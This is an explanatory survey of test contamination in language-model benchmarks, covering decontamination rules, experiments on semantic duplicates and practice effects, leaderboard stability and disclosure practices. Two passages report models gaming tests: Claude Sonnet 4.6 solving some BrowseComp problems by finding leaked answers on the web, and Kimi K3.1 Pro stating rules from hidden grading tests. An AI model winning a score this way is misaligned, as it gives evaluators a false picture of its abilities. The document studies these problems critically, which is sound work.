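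*Jais 3* also shows that the amount of text in eight tokens depends on how the text is split. One widely used method splits an average Arabic word into 4.17 tokens, so a run of eight covers fewer than two words. The Jais developers' own method averages 1.86 tokens per word, so the same run covers more than four. Two developers could both report searching for 8-token runs in Arabic while one was matching little more than single words.

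*MeditronFO* (2026), on medical language models, flags a training example as a possible copy if it shares a run of eight tokens with a test question. It then aligns the two texts to separate chance overlaps from lightly reworded copies.

Even the word "strict" can mislead here. *Tmax* describes longer runs as a "stricter test", but they are stricter about what counts as a match, so more of the training data passes. A reader who expects a strict check to be harder for the developer to pass would misread the phrase.

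Developers also draw different conclusions from similar searches. *K2-Horizon* warns that its search will not find paraphrased or translated test items. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing training data, used the same open-source tool on about 62 million documents and found 243 that overlapped with its benchmarks. It says that removing them ensured "contamination-free inputs", but its search would also miss paraphrased or translated items.

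Anthropic learned how much a search can miss when it examined Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in 2025. According to the system card, the company deleted documents with five or more exact question-and-answer matches. For longer tests, it deleted documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token runs with a test. It also filtered out documents with canary strings, unique codes that test authors add so developers can exclude their material.

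Despite all this, the model gave a suspicious answer to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It had to find a probability as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator. It mistakenly got 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671. It then wrote 237, the correct answer, without any reasoning that led there. Anthropic investigated and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data. It concluded that differences in formatting can cause the search to miss a document.

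*K2-Horizon* lists no matches for either of the 2025 AIME papers. This does not suggest that its training data contained reworded copies, but it does not rule them out either, because a search for near-exact text would have missed them.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two models released in October 2026, describes a search that can find some reworded items. The search shortlists training examples that share runs of words with a test question or are close to it in meaning, as measured by a language model's numerical representation of the text. Another language model then judges each pair, and the developers remove the cases it rates as severe. They tested the judge on thousands of altered test questions, including paraphrases and translations. It caught 87.5% of the variants from one benchmark and 79.1% from another, with one false alarm. The search covered only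 data from post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a pre-trained model.

The Nvidia figures also show why readers need to know what a contamination rate is a percentage of. The developers removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09% of the total, but these matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked. *K2-Horizon* calls contamination "rare" in its data because at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset matched. It may be rare, but readers can learn very little from the share of documents about how much of a test the model could have seen.

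### Estimated performance gain

Researchers have no independent list of contaminated items against which to check a rule. Singh and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better on the items that a rule flags. Their method is called ConTAM, for Contamination Threshold Analysis Method, and has three steps:

1. Give each test item a contamination score from 0 to 1, for instance the share of its tokens that belong to runs found in the training data.
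2. Choose a threshold. Items that score above it count as contaminated and the rest as clean.
3. Calculate the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on all items minus its score on the clean items.

Suppose a model got 700 of 1,000 items right, or 70%. Rule A flags 100 items. The model got 621 of the remaining 900 right, or 69%, so the estimated gain is one point. Rule B flags 400 items. The model got 360 of the remaining 600 right, or 60%, so the estimated gain is ten points.

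The gain also equals the share of items flagged, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between flagged and clean items. Under rule A, the model got 79 of the 100 flagged items right and 69% of the clean ones, so the gain is 0.10 × (79 − 69) = 1 percentage point. Under rule B, it got 340 of the 400 flagged items right, or 85%, and 60% of the clean ones, so the gain is 0.40 × (85 − 60) = 10 percentage points. A small gain can therefore mean that exposure made little difference, or that the rule found only a few of the exposed items.

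A developer could follow either rule and write, "We removed contaminated items." The adjusted score would be 69% under one rule and 60% under the other. A developer who had deleted documents before training could write the same sentence and report an unadjusted 70%.

Singh and colleagues choose a threshold separately for each model and benchmark. They divide the gain at each threshold by its standard error, a measure of how much the gain would vary by chance, and pick the threshold with the highest ratio. They estimate the standard error as the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of clean items. In the example, the standard error is about 1.5 points under rule A and 1.9 under rule B. The ratios are therefore about 0.7 and 5.3, so chance could easily explain the gain under rule A but not the gain under rule B.

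The ConTAM study covered 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family, and searched the training data of both families. It compared four ways of scoring items for contamination. Three came from the contamination searches done for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2. The fourth, new in this study, counts only the longest run of text that an item shares with the training data, so that stock phrases from many different documents do not add up to a high score. With the new method, the study found a statistically significant performance gain from contamination in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three methods.

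Their main finding is that common rules miss contamination that affects scores. Requiring matching runs longer than eight tokens missed items on which the models did better. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, one method found at least some overlap in 67.9% of the items when it required runs of eight tokens, but in only 33.8% when it required ten. Ignoring phrases that occurred just once in the training data also missed items where contamination appeared to affect scores. Allowing a few mismatched tokens, as Meta did, made almost no difference.

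With the best settings, the estimated gain from contamination for the largest Llama 1 model was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. It was at least ten points on three other benchmarks. Developers had often reported effects that were close to zero or negative. Meta found no effect on HumanEval or Big Bench Hard for Llama 2, although that was a different model with different training data.

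The exact effect sizes are uncertain because the method finds only a correlation. Questions whose text appears widely on the web may be easier, in which case a model would do better on the flagged items even if it had never seen them. Choosing the threshold with the strongest result also tends to exaggerate the effect. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and warn that a search through unsuitable scoring methods could favour one that flags easy items.

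An example from Singh and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a match in the training data helped a model. A GSM8K question asks how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The closest match in the training data was the phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not, and Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be a false alarm. But it is hard to see how that phrase would help anyone work out the number of wheels. Their results are good evidence that a poor rule for detecting contamination can produce a near-zero estimate of its effect, but weaker evidence that contamination added 25 points to the score on any particular test.

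### Overlap that does not change the score

Developers can reply, with some evidence, that much overlap is harmless. Singh and colleagues found that rules could flag up to about half the items in two benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, without any significant gain for any of the seven models. *Jais 3* attributes some overlap to Quran verses and standard instructions, which appear both in the benchmarks and in thousands of ordinary documents. One such item matched 11,485 documents. Deleting those documents would remove a lot of normal Arabic text without making the test much fairer.

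*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on filtered text with models trained on randomly selected text, and reports a direct check for contamination. In the larger comparison, the models trained on filtered text scored 2.05 percentage points higher. When the researchers removed 163 test items that shared a 13-word run with the training data, the advantage was nearly the same, at 2.10 points. They also removed overlapping text from the training data, and conclude that a model trained without benchmark overlap "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on".

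That sentence is too strong, since a 13-word search would miss a reworded copy. The paper's main result is less vulnerable to this problem because it is a difference between two groups of models. Missed copies could explain that difference only if they were more common in the filtered text than in the random selection. That is possible, but it is a much narrower concern than whether any copies remained.

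Cheng and colleagues describe work that counts overlap between training and test data as "contamination" only if it raises the score, and treats other overlap as "non-contamination". This definition focuses on what readers care about, but it means a test can be contaminated for one model and clean for another that trained on the same kind of material. Singh and colleagues found significant gains from overlap on GSM8K for Llama 1 models and none for Pythia models, even though the most lenient searches found matches for many of the test items in both sets of training data. They suggest that the Pythia models may not have been capable enough to benefit. A developer who found no effect in a small model would therefore need to check again for a larger one.

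Finding no effect from contamination is not always informative. If a rule flags almost every item as contaminated, too few clean ones remain for a useful comparison, and if it flags almost none, the measured gain from contamination will be small.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cites work showing that inflated scores don't necessarily change the order of models on a leaderboard. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a score is above or below a fixed limit, as with many claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

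### Tests newer than the training data

Writing new test items removes the need to search the training data for copies. If a question did not exist when the developer collected the training data, the data cannot contain a copy of it. Outsiders can use this argument without access to the data, provided they trust the developer's cut-off date. For this reason, benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench periodically add recent questions or programming problems.

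Tan and colleagues take the idea further by testing models on how well they predict newly published text, including news, fiction, code and scientific papers. But they accept that a recent publication date alone does not establish that a test is clean. The argument depends on when the content first appeared, and new publications can contain old material. A new article can quote an old one, a programmer can publish code copied from an earlier project, and someone setting a new exam may reuse an old problem with different numbers.

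The cut-off can also be unclear, because developers often give one date for pre-training but may add newer material during later training. Sainz and colleagues point out that companies have also used what people type into their products to improve models after release. A test that is newer than the pre-training data may therefore be older than some of the data added later.

Using recently released problems also protects a test only for a limited time. Nvidia tested Nemotron 3.5 Super on 454 LiveCodeBench problems released between August 2024 and May 2025. None of them could have been in the training data of a model trained in early 2024. But Nvidia published its report in October 2026, 17 months after the newest problem came out, which left ample time for people to post solutions online. The release dates therefore no longer give readers much reason to think the test is clean, even though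 the benchmark's name is the same.

One apparent way to avoid contamination is to have a language model write the test just before it is used. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) use several models to write new questions, answer them and grade one another's answers. They call the result "contamination-free". To support this, they compared 400 generated items with 491 items from five public benchmarks and found no shared run of 13 words. They infer from this, and from the items being new, that the items "cannot have appeared in any model's prior training".

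The search found no run of 13 consecutive words shared between the generated questions and 491 items from five benchmarks, which shows that the generating models had not copied those items word for word. It doesn't show that the test is uncontaminated, because it did not cover any model's training data, and the models had trained on a large part of the public web. Unrelated collections of text rarely share 13 consecutive words, so zero matches would be expected even if the generated questions resembled something elsewhere online.

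A better argument is that the questions are new. A long question that a model has just written is unlikely to appear anywhere else word for word. But that model and the models being tested probably learned from much of the same text. The question may be a familiar textbook problem with a few details changed, which a search for matching 13-word sequences would miss.

### Tests kept private

Keeping a test private protects it from web crawlers while it stays secret. It also makes the claim that the test is uncontaminated hard to check, since outsiders can't look for similar material in public sources or judge whether the questions are good. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) built private and computer-generated tests for business software. They write that such tests reduce exposure but do not by themselves guarantee that a model has seen none of the material.

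Related material may be public even when the test items are not. Researchers have to license the ACE05 dataset, but Sainz and colleagues note that its detailed labelling guidelines are freely available online. A model could learn from them how difficult cases are supposed to be labelled. The source passages may be public too. Zhang and colleagues also warned that if the owner runs the test through a developer's own service, even the first use may expose the items to the developer.

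Some test owners publish the questions and hide only the answers. This stops a model from learning the official answers, but people can still solve the questions and post their solutions. Chen and colleagues note that researchers must then rely on a central service for their scores and can't easily study individual errors. Owners can instead encrypt the published file, which works as long as nobody leaks the key or posts a readable copy.

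Canary strings offer weaker protection. They do not stop crawlers, so they work only if developers search for the string and delete the documents that contain it. They also fail if someone copies the questions to another site without the string. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large public benchmark. Anthropic had filtered Opus 4.5's training data for that string, so at least one document containing it, perhaps in a slightly different format, had probably got through. But a model can learn the string from a blog post about benchmarks, so reproducing it does not show that the model saw any test questions.

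A model with web access can find the answers during the test, and secrecy about the training data does not prevent this. In a correction to its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved check had flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When the company blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still got five right, and its overall score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

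## Experiments on models that have seen test material, and on readers

Searching the training data can show what test material a model might have seen, but not how much that material raised its score. To measure the effect, researchers train copies of a model with and without the material and compare their scores. Recent experiments of this kind suggest that test material can raise a model's score a lot even if none of the items appear in the training data in their original wording.

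### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They searched that data for semantic duplicates, which teach the solution to a test item in different words. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method.

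They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, in three steps:

1. A language model turned each test item and each training passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each test item, the researchers took the 100 passages in each training dataset whose numbers were most similar to the item's.
3. A second model judged whether each passage was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it accepted.

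This search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. It found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries.

The CodeForces figure depends heavily on how many passages the judge examined, since only 28% of problems had a semantic duplicate as their closest match. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they sampled so little of the pre-training data and because the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate that people had recognised. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates when they checked it against 190 items they had labelled by hand. With 100 passages per problem, even a 1% error rate would give 63% of problems at least one false match if errors were independent. The recheck probably removed many of these, but the true CodeForces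 figure could still be lower than 76%. The MBPP result is more secure, since about 90% of its items had a duplicate as their closest match.

Standard decontamination would have removed very few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published methods on the pairs they had found. The best single method, OpenAI's search for 50-character strings, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.27% of the MBPP ones. Anthropic's full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78% and 0.04%. All the methods together removed about 11% and 0.6%. These figures may somewhat understate how well the methods work, because Olmo's developers had already cleaned the data and probably removed the easiest matches. Still, a developer could follow any of these procedures, truthfully report having done so, and leave nearly all the semantic duplicates in place.

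The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. The share was at least 70% for puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger. The developers have since corrected the error.

Olmo 3's published scores give some idea of the effect. The model solved 18% of ZebraLogic after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in the second stage's data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning. They think the final 4.5-point rise probably came from training on the puzzles. Reinforcement learning could also have improved the model's reasoning, so contamination may explain only part of that rise.

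### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates by splitting three benchmarks in half at random. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, using copies or semantic duplicates of the items in one half. They then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on another benchmark from roughly the same field. If the model had become better at reasoning in general, its score on the control should rise too.

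The table shows the share of correct answers, given as a range where the researchers made several kinds of semantic duplicate. Most figures have a standard error of 1.5 to 4 percentage points.

| Benchmark and extra training | Half used for training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | 66.0% (both halves) | 66.0% (both halves) | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
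| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, none | 36.9% (both halves) | 36.9% (both halves) | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP, none | 46.4% (both halves) | 46.4% (both halves) | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

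On MuSR, the model gained up to 22 points on mysteries that had no duplicate in the fine-tuning data, about as much as on those that did. A developer who had set aside the half without duplicates could call it "held-out", and no search of the training data would find those items. But the score would be a poor guide to how well the model reasons about anything other than MuSR mysteries.

The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and one version made the model considerably worse, perhaps because it changed the puzzles too much. Olmo 3 had also already trained on about half the puzzles, so the "other half" of ZebraLogic was not really unseen. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the other half by seven points.

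Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. Their controls are too weak to establish this. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would give about 24%, so the model's reasoning could improve a good deal before the score moved. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that has little to do with logic grids. The best control was HumanEval, a programming test like MBPP. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, which looks like a real improvement in programming. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a flat control score is only weak evidence against wider improvement.

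It is also unclear how much of the gain depended on duplicates. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the fine-tuning examples, and a better teacher model produced larger gains. Perhaps any set of murder mysteries with good worked solutions would have helped as much. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to fine-tune on new mysteries unrelated to any MuSR item. They did try the passages in Olmo 3's training data that were closest in meaning to MuSR items. These barely changed the score, but none was a MuSR-like problem.

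### What happens at realistic rates

Most models are unlikely to be trained on as much as half a benchmark in such a concentrated form, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common semantic duplicates are in practice. Among the 0.1% of training passages closest in meaning to an MBPP item, about 40% were true duplicates. That amounts to 0.04%, or four in 10,000 training examples, for each test item.

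They then made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and mixed these 500 examples with 9,500 ordinary ones. A second mixture contained exact copies instead, and a third contained no MuSR material. They fine-tuned three models on each mixture for ten passes through the data. The table shows the models' results on the other 125 mysteries. Some figures are calculated from the differences the study reports.

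| Model | No MuSR material | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

Semantic duplicates raised all three models' scores by 10 to 11 points. The Olmo result is the least reliable. After five passes, the clean and contaminated versions scored the same, and part of the later gap came from the clean version's fall from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated version finished only five points above that earlier 57.4%.

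The rate is also less realistic than it sounds. It comes from MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that equivalents are common online, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR. And because all 125 mysteries had duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. The experiment does show that a fairly small amount of benchmark-like material in post-training can raise scores by about ten points, at least for models of this size. The largest commercial models are much bigger and train on far more text, and it isn't clear whether they would gain more or less.

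### What earlier experiments found

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether a leaked item helps a model with that same item. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) from scratch. One version was trained without test material, one with the text of the test items, and one with that text plus the test prompts and answers.

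On SQuAD, the reading test, the clean model scored 9.1 out of 100, the model that had seen the test's text scored 9.8, and the model that had seen both text and answers scored 11.5. Scores on news summaries followed the same pattern. This supports treating leaked text and leaked answers as separate cases, as Sainz and colleagues do. The other two tests are less useful. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, all three models scored about 23%, slightly worse than guessing. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, text alone helped more than text with answers, but the clean model scored 48% on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

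In three of the four tests, scores rose until the training data contained about ten copies of the test material and then fell. With 20 copies, some scores were lower than with none. This makes it hard to estimate the effect on scores from the number of matches found in a search of the training data.

Researchers who continued the pre-training of GPT-2 Large had already found in 2024 that other data from the same domain often helped as much as the test data. Spiesberger and colleagues extended this finding to newer models and to items reworded by machine.

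Models can also forget what they have seen. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that training on enough clean text could make a model forget examples it had seen 144 times. This took five times the "Chinchilla" amount, which is how much text a widely used rule recommends for a model of a given size. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a different model and seven benchmarks. It also found substantial forgetting, but after the same amount of clean text, the examples repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect.

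*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which the model has to write out a solution. The researchers added copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to the pre-training data. The resulting gains on the test grew with the number of copies and the size of the model. The researchers also estimated the lowest prediction error that a model could reach on the test with unlimited clean training data. Nearly all the contaminated models got below it, and by this measure even a single copy mattered. Here too, more training on fresh text reduced the gain.

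A match early in pre-training may therefore have little effect on the finished model, but the ZebraLogic copies came near the end of Olmo 3's training, so their effect had less time to fade. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* also reports that models overfitted most to examples that recurred throughout training, even more than to those seen at the end. A developer who reports only the number of matches leaves out information readers need to judge their effect.

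### Practice at the task without any leaked items

In all these experiments, someone put test items or close variants of them into the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that models can gain just as much without that. A developer may include many multiple-choice questions in pre-training, or choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. They call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. They worry that developers do it to different degrees, so a comparison of scores may reflect how much each model was trained on the test task.

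They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and compared models trained before and after November 2023. Newer models might do better simply because developers used more computing power to train them, so the researchers adjusted for this with the formula

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pre-training and *r* is the accuracy from guessing. The first term lets accuracy rise with computing power above a threshold, *c*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

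Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same practice: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

This fits the idea that the newer models had already practised, but they could also have differed from the older ones in other ways. Two further experiments support the practice explanation. When the researchers gave practice to only some of the older models, those models pulled ahead of the rest by about as much as the newer ones had. The researchers also changed the format of the tests. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by how likely the model finds each answer, and newer models had no lead in that format. They had a large lead when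 the same items were rewritten as multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers dropped the multiple-choice format. If the newer models had memorised these questions, they should have kept at least some of their lead in either format.

The prompts in this study contained between five and 25 worked examples, depending on the benchmark, so the tests were not zero-shot. But a model could get the same practice before a zero-shot test, and a search for leaked test items would find nothing.

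A later paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), uses the term "zero-shot" in just this way. It compares 61 models on 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model on up to 50,000 examples from a benchmark's own training set before testing it "zero-shot". The paper explains the procedure fully, so its readers are unlikely to be misled, but someone who saw only a table of "zero-shot" scores would not know that the models had been trained on the benchmark.

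The same paper offers the best evidence that equal practice makes comparisons more reliable. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. Tau is 1 if the benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they do so for half the pairs. On average, it rose from 0.52 without the extra practice to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ordered an average of 76% of model pairs the same way before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

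Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar result for models fine-tuned to solve maths problems. In published scores, models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average 27 points ahead of the original. After every model had practised, the lead almost vanished. However, some models based on DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage, so practice does not explain all of the gains.

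There are two reasons to be careful with the 27 points. The scores before practice came from the developers' papers and those after it from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so some of the change may be due to different test conditions. The models also practised on the test questions. Each trained first on one question with its answer, then on the rest without answers, with a reward for agreeing with its own most common response. Many definitions would count this as contamination. To check for memorisation, Wang and Heckel let the models practise on half of another maths benchmark and compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but the models had still practised on the same type of problem.

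A comparison after equal practice suits a company that plans to fine-tune whichever model it picks. Someone who will use a model as released needs to know how it performs without extra training, even if its advantage over other models comes entirely from earlier practice. Giving every model equal practice is also expensive and requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack.

Having the evaluator tune every model before the test might improve developers' incentives, though. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers. It proves that under current practice the game has no stable outcome, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing its training. With the evaluator's tuning, and under mild conditions, the game has a single stable outcome, which ranks the models by underlying quality.

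Another way to check whether a model has merely practised familiar tasks is to change them slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a test on 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop.

The paper also reports a more specific sign of exposure on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. A judge model found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had stated rules from the hidden grading tests in nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. The researchers also separately asked the newer model to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. Its list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests enforce, although the task did not mention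 them. A model could perhaps guess these ranges from music theory, so the difference between the two versions is better evidence of exposure.

### Whether rankings survive

Some researchers reply that contamination matters less than it seems, because most people use benchmarks to compare models. If every model has seen the same public test, their scores may rise together without changing the ranking.

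Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this with published results for 47 models on four benchmarks, covering both the original wording of each question and a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase, while one that can solve the problem should do about equally well on both. Since some paraphrases are harder than the originals, they compared each model's drop with that of an uncontaminated model.

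The models ranked in almost the same order on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.997 (1 would mean identical rankings). No model moved by more than three places. Only three of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an advantage on the original wording that a second check with newly written questions confirmed.

A method that could not detect contamination would also have found stable rankings. Xiao and Cheng therefore tested their method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. It flagged between 62% and 86% of the models trained on the original wording, and none of those given only the legitimate training questions. A heavily contaminated model that they added to the GSM8K ranking dropped 17 places when they switched to paraphrases. So the method could have found large differences in memorisation among the 47 models if there had been any.

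However, the method flagged none of the models that had trained on the paraphrases, because their scores on the paraphrases had risen too. The newly written questions did expose these models. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on some items can raise scores on other items in the same benchmark. Such gains might also carry over to newly written questions, in which case neither check would detect them.

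This probably explains why the study seems to contradict Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that giving models equal practice moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking. Xiao and Cheng tested whether models had memorised particular wording, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for practice at the whole task. Both findings can be right, because memorised questions may not distort the ranking even if it depends heavily on how much each developer trained for the test.

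The 47 models are also fairly old, since the results date from 2024. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four newer models before any post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Sometimes it went on to produce other questions from the test with their official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K. In one case it copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K.

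This is very strong evidence that the questions were in ERNIE's training data, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score. The researchers recalculated each model's average, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

Marking all those questions wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them by itself. The published figures suggest that it could have solved most. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the questions it had not reproduced made up 19.9% of the test. It must have answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the questions it had reproduced. On OpenBookQA, the corresponding figures are 97% and 99%. By the method of Singh and colleagues, which compares the full score with the score on the clean items, the gain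 on GSM8K would be about five points instead of 74.

Those estimates could be too low, because ERNIE may also have trained on questions that it failed to reproduce word for word. The true figures presumably lie between the results of the two methods. ERNIE had led the second-placed model by about five points on average, so it is unclear whether it would have kept first place. The case shows that one model can have seen far more of a test than its rivals, and Xiao and Cheng would also expect the ranking to be less reliable in that situation.

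Correcting a contaminated score is difficult even with a clean version of the model for comparison. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that a correction can produce the right average even when it is wrong on individual questions. For example, if it leaves the model's chance of success ten points too high on half the questions and pushes it ten points too low on the other half, the average will match the clean model's.

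### How wording affects readers

These experiments measure how exposure to test material affects a model's score. A separate question is whether the description of a test changes what people conclude from that score. Medical researchers have run randomised trials on a similar problem.

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues studied "spin", wording that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results justify. They collected abstracts that had spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome, and wrote a version of each without the spin. They randomly assigned half of 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin and the other half to read one without, and asked them all to rate the treatment's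 benefit from 0 to 10.

Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. The effect was modest and could have been very small. But the same clinicians also rated the trial as less rigorous, so some may have noticed that the conclusion went too far.

Shinohara and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, gave primary care doctors in Japan an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. Unlike in an earlier trial, the two groups did not differ significantly in how beneficial they thought the treatment was, but the doctors who saw the overstatement considered the study less valid.

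Both trials tested conclusions that overstated the results, whereas a term like "held-out" can be accurate and still mislead someone who assumes a different meaning. The clinicians could also check the conclusion against the main results, which they had been given. A reader who misunderstood "held-out" could not discover the mistake from a score of 62%, so the effect could be larger than in medicine. It could also be smaller, if readers pay little attention to the term. A direct test would give two groups the same score, one with only the term and one with a sentence explaining what the developers had kept apart. It would then ask both groups how well they expect the model to do on new problems.

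## Surveys of what papers and model reports disclose

Readers can check a claim such as "uncontaminated" only if the developer explains what it looked for and what it found. Surveys suggest that most developers don't, although the share depends a lot on how much detail the surveyors required.

### How many developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues examined one leading model from each of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. For each model, they collected the papers, technical reports and company web pages, listed the public benchmarks on which the developer had reported scores, and searched for words such as "contamination" and "overlap". A model passed if its training data was public, since anyone could then measure its overlap with the benchmarks. It also passed if the developer had published overlap figures and clearly explained how it calculated them. Developers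 whose models failed could dispute the result.

Nine of the 30 models passed. Four had open training data: Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2. The developers of the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence) had published an analysis. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 Pro gave too little detail about its method to pass, and the surveyors found no analysis for the remaining 20.

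This was a low bar, because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of a developer's method. Apple passed because it described filtering its training data, which Zhang and colleagues treated as an implicit report of zero overlap. GPT-4 passed even though they also use it as an example of an unsupported claim. OpenAI had said there was no contamination in a test of Codeforces programming problems. An outsider then reported on Twitter that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

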